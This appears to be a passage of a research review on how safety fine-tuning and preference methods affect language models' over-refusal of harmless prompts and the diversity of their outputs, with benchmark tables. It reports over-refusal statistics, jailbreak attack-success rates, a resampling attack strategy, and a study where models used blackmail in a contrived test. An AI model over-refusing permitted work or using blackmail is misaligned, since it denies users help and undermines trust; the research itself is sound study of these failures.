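Dropping the refusal sentence raised the model's answer rate on safe XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. That 32-point change is larger than the 25-point gap in XSTest over-refusal that Nguyen and colleagues found between SFT and ORPO with the same base model, although the two teams used different judges.

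The model trained with the polite opening over-refused almost as much as the model trained with a real refusal sentence, even though the polite opening contains no refusal. A fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal whatever it means, probably because it appears only on answers to harmful prompts, so the model easily learns to associate it with the words in those prompts. Varying the refusal sentence reduced over-refusal, but less than removing it did.

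Kim and Kim also tested whether refusals were linked to particular words. They chose five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained one model for each, with the refusal sentence only on answers to prompts that contained that keyword. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions about each keyword. Every model answered 6 to 17 percentage points fewer of the questions about its own keyword than the other four models did on average. The smaller gaps were only about three questions, but the difference was in the same direction for all five keywords.

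Training on reasons alone, without the refusal sentence, appears to help Llama tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the gain for Mistral-7B is unclear. If every response that is not a full answer counts as a refusal, the AdvBench and XSTest rates give Llama a d' of about 1.8 with the refusal sentence and 2.6 without it. Mistral's d' is 2.3 with the sentence and 2.4 without it. That difference is within rounding error, so Mistral's lower over-refusal could be mostly a change in its threshold for refusing. On MaliciousInstruct, both models answered 6% of the harmful prompts after training on reasons alone, up from 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. On four tougher safety benchmarks, dropping the refusal sentence made almost no difference.

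### Harmless parts of harmful prompts

SFT on refusals of harmful prompts can also teach a model to link the harmless parts of those prompts to refusing. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, the harmless parts are the polite request for help and the mention of making a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such cues refusal triggers.

To test for them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve documents. They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B that other developers had modified to stop refusing. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts, and after SFT on refusals alone it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the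 loss, it still refused 71.4%.

GPT-4o also rewrote the cleaned prompts in three steps, making them less like the originals each time. With the same 80% weight on harmless examples, the refusal rate fell to 45.4% for the most distant versions. This fits the trigger account, but the distant versions were also vaguer and may have looked less risky for that reason alone. Even before training, the model refused slightly fewer of them.

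### Refusal gradients that add up

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain over-refusal by how the gradients of different examples combine. Take a harmless prompt that looks harmful, and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. One small SFT step on harmful prompts changes m by about

η ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harm⟩

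where η is the learning rate and g_harm is the average SFT gradient for harmful prompts with refusals. The other two gradients are for the harmless prompt, once with a refusal as the target and once with the helpful answer. If g_harm resembles g_refuse more than g_help, training on harmful prompts makes the model readier to refuse the harmless one.

The formula holds for any small SFT step, so the evidence comes from the measurement. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that g_harm did resemble g_refuse more. Gradients from different harmful prompts were also very similar to each other, so their effects accumulate, while gradients from harmless lookalikes were scattered. A few correctly answered lookalikes must therefore counteract a strong and consistent push towards refusal.

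They add that the model's activations for harmful prompts and lookalikes can be told apart in its middle layers but overlap more in later ones. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that the model still uses.

Their remedy, GOAL, removes the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along the main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts. It also trains the model to keep its activations for lookalikes and harmful prompts apart. They compared GOAL with plain SFT on the same kind of data (200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes). Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26.5% of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset before training, 66.0% after plain SFT and 77.0% after GOAL. Plain SFT on well-chosen examples was therefore enough to gain about 40 points, compared with about 50 for GOAL. GOAL's success does not directly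 confirm the explanation either, because GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged.

These explanations are compatible. A stock opening makes the refusals more alike, which should make their gradients more alike too. When harmful and harmless prompts share harmless wording, those gradients can also affect how the model responds to the harmless ones. No trial has varied all of these factors together to find out which matters most.

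### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The simplest remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the SFT data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of these additions by training on the same harmful prompts in the same order, with and without the harmless ones.

The researchers sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes led to a harmful answer. Each training target was one of the model's own safe answers. In the mixed runs, they alternated these examples with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The table gives the results in percent.

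| Training prompts | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half of the harmful prompts | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest half, plus harmless jailbreak-style prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half, plus harmless jailbreak-style prompts | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

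The harmless prompts cut over-refusal on jailbreak-style prompts by 35 points and raised attack success by three points. With the same harmless prompts in the mixture, using the random half of the harmful prompts led to 19 points less over-refusal on jailbreak-style prompts than using the hardest half.

None of the runs clearly improved the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The starting model has a rough d' (a measure of this ability) of 2.0 on the jailbreak-style prompts, if every response without harmful content counts as a refusal. Training on only the hardest harmful prompts lowered d' to 1.0, while the runs that mixed in harmless prompts reached 1.7 and 1.9. The harmless prompts therefore mainly repaired damage from the rest of the training.

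A small set of lookalikes can also reduce refusals more than a much larger set of ordinary instructions. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned versions of their harmful prompts. The modified Llama model's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset was 59.2% with the new examples, compared with 99.9% with the ordinary instructions. Its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was higher with the new examples, at 8.0% compared with 1.4%.

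In Xue and colleagues' figures, over-refusal is at or above the starting model's level on all five harmless test sets, although they write that their data brought it below that level. Their comparison model also seems unusually poor. It refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems even though its training data included 22,000 ordinary instructions, whereas Lu and colleagues saw no such problem with a mixture of similar size. The weighting of harmful and harmless examples in training may be responsible.

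### Contrastive refinement before safety training

Lu and colleagues added a stage before SFT instead of changing the SFT data. They measured how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's first output token on another. This effect was already strong between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes before SFT, and SFT barely changed it. Refusals learned on harmful prompts therefore carry over to the lookalikes.

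Lu and colleagues add a stage called contrastive refinement before ordinary safety SFT. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 safe lookalikes, without any answers. It freezes the later layers and trains the model to give similar activations to prompts of the same kind and different activations to prompts of different kinds. Lu and colleagues report less over-refusal with safety preserved. However, the lookalikes are XSTest's safe prompts, so the XSTest results do not show how the method handles unfamiliar prompts.

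The natural alternative to contrastive refinement is to add the same lookalikes, with helpful answers, to the SFT data. Chen and colleagues trained three chat models each way and ran five over-refusal tests on them. Contrastive refinement did better than plain SFT in only seven of the 15 over-refusal comparisons and scored lower in all six safety comparisons. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their models had already had safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues designed contrastive refinement for models that had not. Still, these results give little reason to prefer it to simply adding lookalikes.

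### Refusals the model writes itself

Who writes a refusal may matter as well as its form. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to a 1.9-billion-parameter model at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They could take the chosen refusals from a human-written collection or use a system prompt to make the model write its own.

They report that the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. The model's own refusals had neither effect. They attribute the difference to the high perplexity of the human-written refusals, meaning that the model assigned the wording a low probability, so training had to change the model a great deal to raise it.

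The report gives no figures for either effect, and its example suggests another explanation. The human-written refusal of a request for a computer virus is a stock apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal mentions viruses. Kim and Kim found that reasons naming the requested act reduced over-refusal, so the model's own refusals could help partly because they are more specific. Self-written answers alone do not prevent over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues used only the model's own safe answers, and the refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts still reached 83.8%.

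### Safe completions instead of refusals

A bigger change is to replace the refusal with a partly helpful answer. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 after finding that refusal training left models sensitive to phrasing. Its earlier model o3 gave full details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared the approaches on two otherwise matched models. In safe-completion training, the SFT examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

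r = h × s

where h rates helpfulness and s rates safety, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a refusal can still earn a reward by suggesting something useful.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completion model also had a third fewer answers rated clearly unsafe. Reviewers found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

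On clearly malicious prompts, automatic helpfulness scores rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The trial changed both the reward and the SFT examples, so it does not show what the new examples would achieve alone.

Safe completions also make refusals harder to measure. A response that declines the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest does not fit neatly into H or B, and a string matcher might count it as a refusal or as compliance.

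### Consequences for comparing SFT with SimPO

A fair comparison of the two methods requires the same prompts and chosen answers, and the same proportions of harmful prompts, ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Changing any of these proportions can shift over-refusal by tens of percentage points. The chosen answers must also match word for word, including any stock opening.

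Training both methods on the same refusals may still favour one of them. For a given pair weight, SimPO's length normalisation makes the training signal on the opening words of a 10-token refusal ten times as strong as in a 100-token refusal that gives reasons. The SFT loss weights those words equally in both. A trial should therefore repeat the comparison with at least two styles of refusal, such as a stock sentence and an explanation that names the request.

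SimPO training pairs that mark needless refusals as mistakes contain information that SFT lacks, so comparing the two methods requires a control for the rejected answers. A second SimPO run, with weaker helpful answers as the rejected ones, would separate the effect of that information from the effect of the loss.

Researchers should also compare B between models with similar H, as Kasliwal and colleagues did for most of their methods. One of these methods subtracts the weights of a model trained to comply from those of a model trained to refuse, then adds the difference to the original model at an adjustable strength. On health prompts, increasing the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's H from 47.2% to 89.0% and its B from 4.2% to 40.2%. Two teams using this method at different strengths could easily think they had tested different methods. SimPO's learning rate, margin and number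 of steps can create the same problem, so a trial should report several settings for each method and compare the methods at settings where H is about equal.

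## Measurements of output diversity

Models with the same refusal rates can differ in how varied their answers are. Safety training can make refusals sound more alike, answers to harmless prompts more uniform, and the decision to refuse more consistent across repeated samples of the same prompt. Different effects matter to different people, and some are desirable.

Uniform refusals do users little harm, because users don't need refusals to be worded in many different ways. They also help developers who count refusals by string matching. They become a problem when a stock sentence replaces useful reasons or a helpline number, or when it spreads to responses to harmless requests, as fixed openings did in the trials that changed the refusal examples.

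Uniform answers to harmless prompts are a loss for people who want story ideas or a range of opinions, for developers who use a model to write training data, and for anyone who samples many attempts at a hard problem in the hope that one succeeds.

When a prompt is harmful, it is safer for a model's responses to agree on refusing. Suppose two models each have an H of 90%. The first always refuses nine prompts in ten and never refuses the tenth, while the second refuses each prompt 90% of the time. An attacker who sends each prompt 16 times will get at least one answer to 10% of the prompts from the first model and 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) from the second. When a prompt is harmless, this agreement hurts the user, who can't get an answer by asking again.

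### How the metrics work

Researchers usually sample several answers to each prompt, often 16, and measure how much they differ.

The distinct n-grams metric measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the simplest version of the metric divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. This favours short answers, because longer texts repeat more of their n-grams. The expectation-adjusted version instead divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary.

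Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The metric is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1.

The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a sample effectively contains. For n answers, the calculation has three steps:

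1. Put the similarity of every pair of answers into an n × n table, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ, which add up to 1. If the answers fall into unrelated groups of identical texts, each group's share of the sample is an eigenvalue and the rest are zero.
3. Calculate exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The table works this out for 16 refusals.

| The 16 refusals | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Embedding distance |
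|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two unrelated kinds, 12 and 4 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Two unrelated kinds, 8 and 8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| All unrelated | 1/16, sixteen times | 16 | 1 |

For the split of 12 and 4, the sum is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562, and e^0.562 is about 1.75. The score is below 2 because 12 of the 16 are of one kind.

The metrics can disagree. Sixteen refusals that make the same point in different words would score high on distinct n-grams but close to zero on embedding distance. None of the metrics is sensitive to harm. Twelve identical refusals and four identical harmful answers would also have a Vendi score of about 1.75 if the two texts were unrelated. Greater diversity on a harmful prompt can therefore mean a model is less safe, so researchers need to separate refusals from other answers before they measure how varied the wording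 is.

### Early evidence from summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023) provided early evidence that SFT keeps more diversity than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs.

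Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. The difference between the two methods was much smaller when comparing summaries of different posts. A third metric, based on whether sentences imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF produced better summaries, including of news articles, which were not in the training data.

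However, initial experiments with models trained to follow general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the metrics, which suit short outputs, were responsible. They also noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

They also strengthened the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to the SFT model, hoping to recover some diversity, but summaries of the same post became even less varied. Such a penalty therefore does not necessarily preserve diversity, so its absence from SimPO is weak evidence that SimPO reduces diversity.

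The form of the penalty may also affect diversity. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) replaced DPO's implicit reverse KL penalty with several alternatives. Reverse KL usually gave the best alignment but reduced diversity, and the alternatives allowed a compromise between the two.

### Six methods compared

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in its published form in March 2026, measured both diversity and safety. Its starting point was a LLaMA-7B model after SFT on ordinary instructions. The researchers trained copies of it on ordinary and safety preferences with four methods:

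- PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used;
- DPO;
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad instead of from pairs;
- ORPO.

They also tested best-of-16, which involves no further training of the model. The SFT model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one.

The table gives results at a sampling temperature of 1, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Diversity is averaged over four sets of harmless prompts. The other columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are used to test whether the training generalises.

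| Method | Embedding distance | Distinct n-grams | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.28 | 0.77 | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | – | – | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| PPO | 0.28 | 0.77 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| KTO | 0.24 | 0.78 | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| ORPO | 0.29 | 0.80 | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |

The differences in diversity between methods were small. Compared with SFT, embedding distance was about 15% lower after KTO and 6% lower after DPO, while ORPO and PPO hardly changed it. No preference method reduced the average variety of wording. Temperature had a much larger effect than the choice of method. On the AlpacaFarm test prompts, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the SFT model's embedding distance from 0.258 to 0.069. The preprint of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* concluded that tuning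 the temperature could "largely" make up for lost diversity, but the published version changed "largely" to "partially".

The averages above come from the separate metrics because the paper's combined diversity score has errors. The paper describes this score as an average of three metrics, but the reported values match an average of only two, embedding distance and distinct n-grams. For the summarisation test, the values match 1 minus that average, so a higher score there means less diversity.

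The safety results can't show whether preference training is better than SFT, because the SFT model wasn't trained on safety data. The four trained preference methods all used the same safety data, and ORPO generalised worst among them. The paper suggests that ORPO's SFT term may be responsible. But the ranking changed with the model. On Qwen2, KTO was the safest of the three preference methods tested, with harmful answers to 16.9% of BeaverTails prompts, and DPO, at 42.4%, was not much safer than ORPO, at 47.6%.

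After every method, LLaMA falsely refused 5.2% or less of the ordinary instructions in the test. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a much harder test.

The diversity measurements used only harmless prompts, so they don't show how much the wording of refusals varies. The best-of-16 results give indirect evidence on whether repeated samples agree, because best-of-16 can only improve on a single sample if the 16 answers differ. On BeaverTails, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 58.1% to 45.3%. Apart from judging errors and chance, the SFT model must therefore have given harmful answers in some samples and acceptable ones in others for at least about 13% of the prompts. At a temperature of 0.1, where the samples are nearly identical, the improvement was only four points.

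The other models' rates of harmful answers hardly changed with temperature. DPO's rate on BeaverTails was 12.6% at temperature 0.1 and 11.0% at 1.0. The prompts a model refuses may still change when its overall rate is stable, because some prompts could start to draw harmful answers while others stop.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Comparing only finished models can hide which stage of training reduced diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, coding, story writing and answering contested questions.

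Two lines of 7-billion-parameter models, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with different data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, while Instruct was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's embedding distance. The measurements cover only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

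| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both lines ended with about a third of their original diversity, but nearly all of Think's loss occurred during SFT, whereas DPO caused a substantial part of Instruct's. Kirk and colleagues' contrast between SFT and later training therefore does not hold in general. Six other models, trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of their original diversity on average.

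Karouzos and colleagues argue that the data determined where diversity was lost, because the two lines used the same methods in the same order. Think probably had a narrower set of answers to imitate because they came from two teacher models. That would have left little diversity for DPO to remove, which would explain its small effect in Think.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled, because the two lines also differed in their sources, the form of their answers and their DPO pairs, among other things. Instruct's SFT also started from Think's SFT model rather than the pretrained one, so the 38% loss is the net loss after two rounds of SFT. The second round recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed, so SFT can also increase diversity.

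The models' outputs often became less varied in meaning while their wording became more varied, so counting distinct n-grams alone would have missed the loss. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, averaged over tasks, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions about format and content. The same distinction between losing unwanted answers and losing variety among acceptable ones applies to refusals, since a model that stops giving harmful answers must become less varied on harmful prompts.

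None of the 15 tasks tested safety, so the study cannot show how SFT or DPO changed the variety of Olmo's refusals, or whether safety examples contributed to the diversity losses on those tasks.

### When SFT increases diversity

SFT should reproduce the variety of its examples if the model learns them well enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with the people whose answers they learned to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, C, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. The collision ratio is

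R = C(model) / C(examples)

An R above 1 means the model's refusals are less varied than its training examples, and an R below 1 means they are more varied. Suppose half the refusals in a training set are brief and half add a helpline number. If only these two kinds are counted, C for the training set is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the trained model gives the brief kind 90% of the time, its C is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and R is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64.

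Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to three social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than people's. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

Smaller data sets sometimes made the match with human diversity worse. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering. When the researchers used solutions to programming problems instead, two models started with more varied solutions than human programmers and two with less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

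They also proved a limit on the mismatch:

|C(model) − C(examples)| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the amount by which the model's average SFT loss per answer exceeds the lowest possible value. The loss must be measured on the whole population of answers, not only on the training examples. If the excess is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The guarantee is weaker for long answers because the excess accumulates over tokens. An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 for a 100-token refusal, which allows a difference of up to 0.32.

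These results fit the losses in Olmo 3. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its training examples, which may be low if only one or two models wrote them. A safety data set with 1,000 refusals, like that of Lu and colleagues, might also be too small for a model to match its variety. However, the threshold of 3,000 comes from multiple-choice surveys and may not apply to refusals, which are free text.

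### Preference methods that preserve diversity

Several teams have changed DPO's loss or its pairs to keep answers varied. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the loss. They started from the ideal solution for DPO, which for two competing answers makes

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer answer y. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a brief refusal to one with reasons, and the reference model gives both equally often. With β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, so the ideal model gives the brief refusal 99.9999% of the time. SFT on examples in the same proportions would aim for 80%.

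Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses separate constants for the trained model and the reference model:

loss = −log σ( α log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − β log[π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The exponent in the ideal solution is now 1/α. If the reference model still gives both responses equal probability, raising α to 0.2 lowers the brief refusal's share to 99.9%, and raising it to 1 lowers the share to 80%. Setting α equal to β gives DPO. Setting β to zero removes the reference model and leaves the core of SimPO's loss. The chat experiments kept β at 0.1, so they did not test a β of zero.

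Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on general preference data and compared their method with DPO sampled at higher temperatures. Their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality in all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. Raising the temperature soon turned DPO's answers into nonsense, whereas raising α in their method reduced quality more gradually.

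In separate experiments on mathematics, the extra variety helped with the hardest problems when the model had many attempts, but plain DPO did better on easy and medium ones. Slocum and colleagues report in slides that 30–40% of DPO's samples on difficult mathematics problems were duplicates. Their main experiments did not test refusals or safety.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced DivPO, which keeps DPO's loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. DivPO samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and uses the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most typical poor answer as the rejected one. They tested it on inventing personas, a task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. DivPO made the personas' details up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did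 when both methods kept sampling new answers during training. On a story task, they report a 74.6% increase in diversity.

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) added the safety check that the earlier work lacked. Its method, ReDiPO, takes ideas from the pretrained model, which still gives varied answers, and has the instruction-tuned model rewrite them in its own style. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes poor ones. ReDiPO then pairs answers of similar quality, marks the more unusual answer in each pair as chosen, and trains on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

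The table shows the number of distinct answers among repeated samples on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended prompts. The figures in brackets are the percentage of direct harmful requests from HarmBench that drew a harmful answer.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 8.78 (41.3) | 8.17 (55.4) | 8.79 (52.5) |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.56 (4.2) | 5.57 (10.4) | 5.16 (22.5) |
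| The same, then DPO | 2.56 (6.3) | 5.17 (9.2) | 3.67 (36.7) |
| The same, then DivPO | 2.57 (5.0) | 5.23 (9.2) | 4.97 (25.0) |
| The same, then ReDiPO | 6.00 (2.9) | 7.43 (8.3) | 7.42 (19.2) |

ReDiPO recovered much of the lost variety without a detectable loss of safety. It produced harmful answers slightly less often than the instruction-tuned models, but the differences were within the margin of error and each result comes from a single run. Samuel and colleagues did not test over-refusal. Llama's score on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 74.3% to 68.4%.

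DivPO made little difference in Samuel and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their prompts were broader than the narrow tasks on which Lanchantin and colleagues had both trained and tested it. Samuel and colleagues ran DivPO only as a baseline for their own method.

ReDiPO greatly increased diversity, while the plain DPO baseline, which used the same loss, left it unchanged or reduced it. When Samuel and colleagues picked ReDiPO's preference pairs at random on OLMo, the diversity score fell from 7.43 to 5.76, close to the starting level. The choice of pairs therefore accounts for most of the gain. SimPO could likewise produce more or less diverse output than SFT, depending on which answers are preferred in its training pairs.

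Training that increases diversity can also make a model less safe. DDPO, a method for creative writing, gives more weight to pairs with unusual chosen answers. Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with it on creative-writing prompts, and the number of distinct answers rose to 6.83. But the model gave harmful answers to 29.6% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 4.2% before training and 7.5% after training with ReDiPO on the same prompts.

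### The missing measurement for SimPO

A literature search found no study that measures how varied refusals are after SimPO and after SFT. Meng and colleagues compared individual answers from models trained with SimPO and DPO. In one example, the SimPO model grouped its advice under headings, while the DPO model gave a long list of bullet points. A single answer from each model can show a difference in style, but not how much either model's answers to the same prompt would vary.

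A direct test would need the same controls as a comparison of refusal rates, including matched prompts, chosen refusals and H, with at least three random seeds per method. It could go as follows:

1. Write several refusals for each training prompt in known proportions, such as half brief and half with reasons. In a second data set, give every prompt the same stock refusal. Comparing the two would show whether each method reproduces the variety of its examples.
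2. Train copies of one instruction-tuned model by SFT and SimPO on each data set, with harmful replies as SimPO's rejected answers.
3. Sample 16 answers to each of several hundred new prompts, including harmful requests, harmless lookalikes and open-ended harmless requests.
4. Separate refusals from mixed responses and other answers. Measure the wording and meaning of the refusals alone, using the same number for each prompt, because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers.
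5. Record how many of the 16 answers to each prompt are refusals, and report the share of harmful prompts that drew at least one harmful answer.

The test would also need to check quality, because garbled text can look diverse. Much of the Hausa text that Lemofouet and colleagues collected was garbled.

If SimPO's refusals were less varied than SFT's after both models were trained on the varied examples, the preference loss would be the likely cause. Equal repetitiveness after training on the stock refusal would only show that both models had learned it. Researchers who still have matched SFT and SimPO models could, without further training, sample responses to each prompt repeatedly and count how often they agree on whether to refuse.

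## What each training stage does to refusals in full pipelines

Most preference pairs in the safety trials were about safety, but developers who train a complete assistant use many more pairs about general helpfulness, with safety as one topic among several. In the open pipelines with published scores for each stage, SFT produced most of the refusals. The preference stage then often removed some of them, along with many refusals of harmless prompts.

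### Gemini after SFT and after full training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short research update from June 2026, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. The company's interpretability team applied only SFT, with Gemini's own training mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

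The team measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. They also tested how the models handled ethical dilemmas, whether the models noticed they were being tested, and whether they cheated on a programming task scored by a timing script. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The results before and after the later stages were "remarkably similar", which the team had not expected. They warned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

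Among several objections in the comments on the post, one reader asked whether SFT includes training a model to imitate the answers of another model that had a special system prompt. The definition matters because the answers may come from a model that has already had preference training or reinforcement learning, in which case SFT would pass on refusals that another method first produced.

A follow-up experiment by Google DeepMind suggests that SFT can pass on habits in this way. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model gave responses doubting that the year was 2026 and sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test. Training on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts produced much less of both behaviours.

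Another reader suggested that Google DeepMind might simply be bad at safety reinforcement learning. If the later stages barely trained refusals, the comparison is weak evidence of what those stages could achieve. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues got a better balance between safety and over-refusal from reinforcement learning than from further SFT, using rewards designed for that balance.

Other readers asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, and whether the experiment used exactly the same SFT data and settings as the released models. Similar final rates could also hide changes that cancelled out between stages, which scores for every stage can reveal.

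### Stage-by-stage scores for Tülu 3

*Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) provides an early set of such scores for models that went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. For every test shown except XSTest, a correct response is a refusal.

| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: final |
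|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| Average of all six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The average fell by five or six points at the DPO stage. Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in a well-known type of jailbreak, accounted for about half of that fall in the 8B model and three quarters in the 70B model. Refusals of direct requests in HarmBench fell less, although the drop varied by topic. The 8B model refused every request for misinformation after SFT, 85.2% after DPO and 79.6% at the end, but it refused every harassment request at all three stages.

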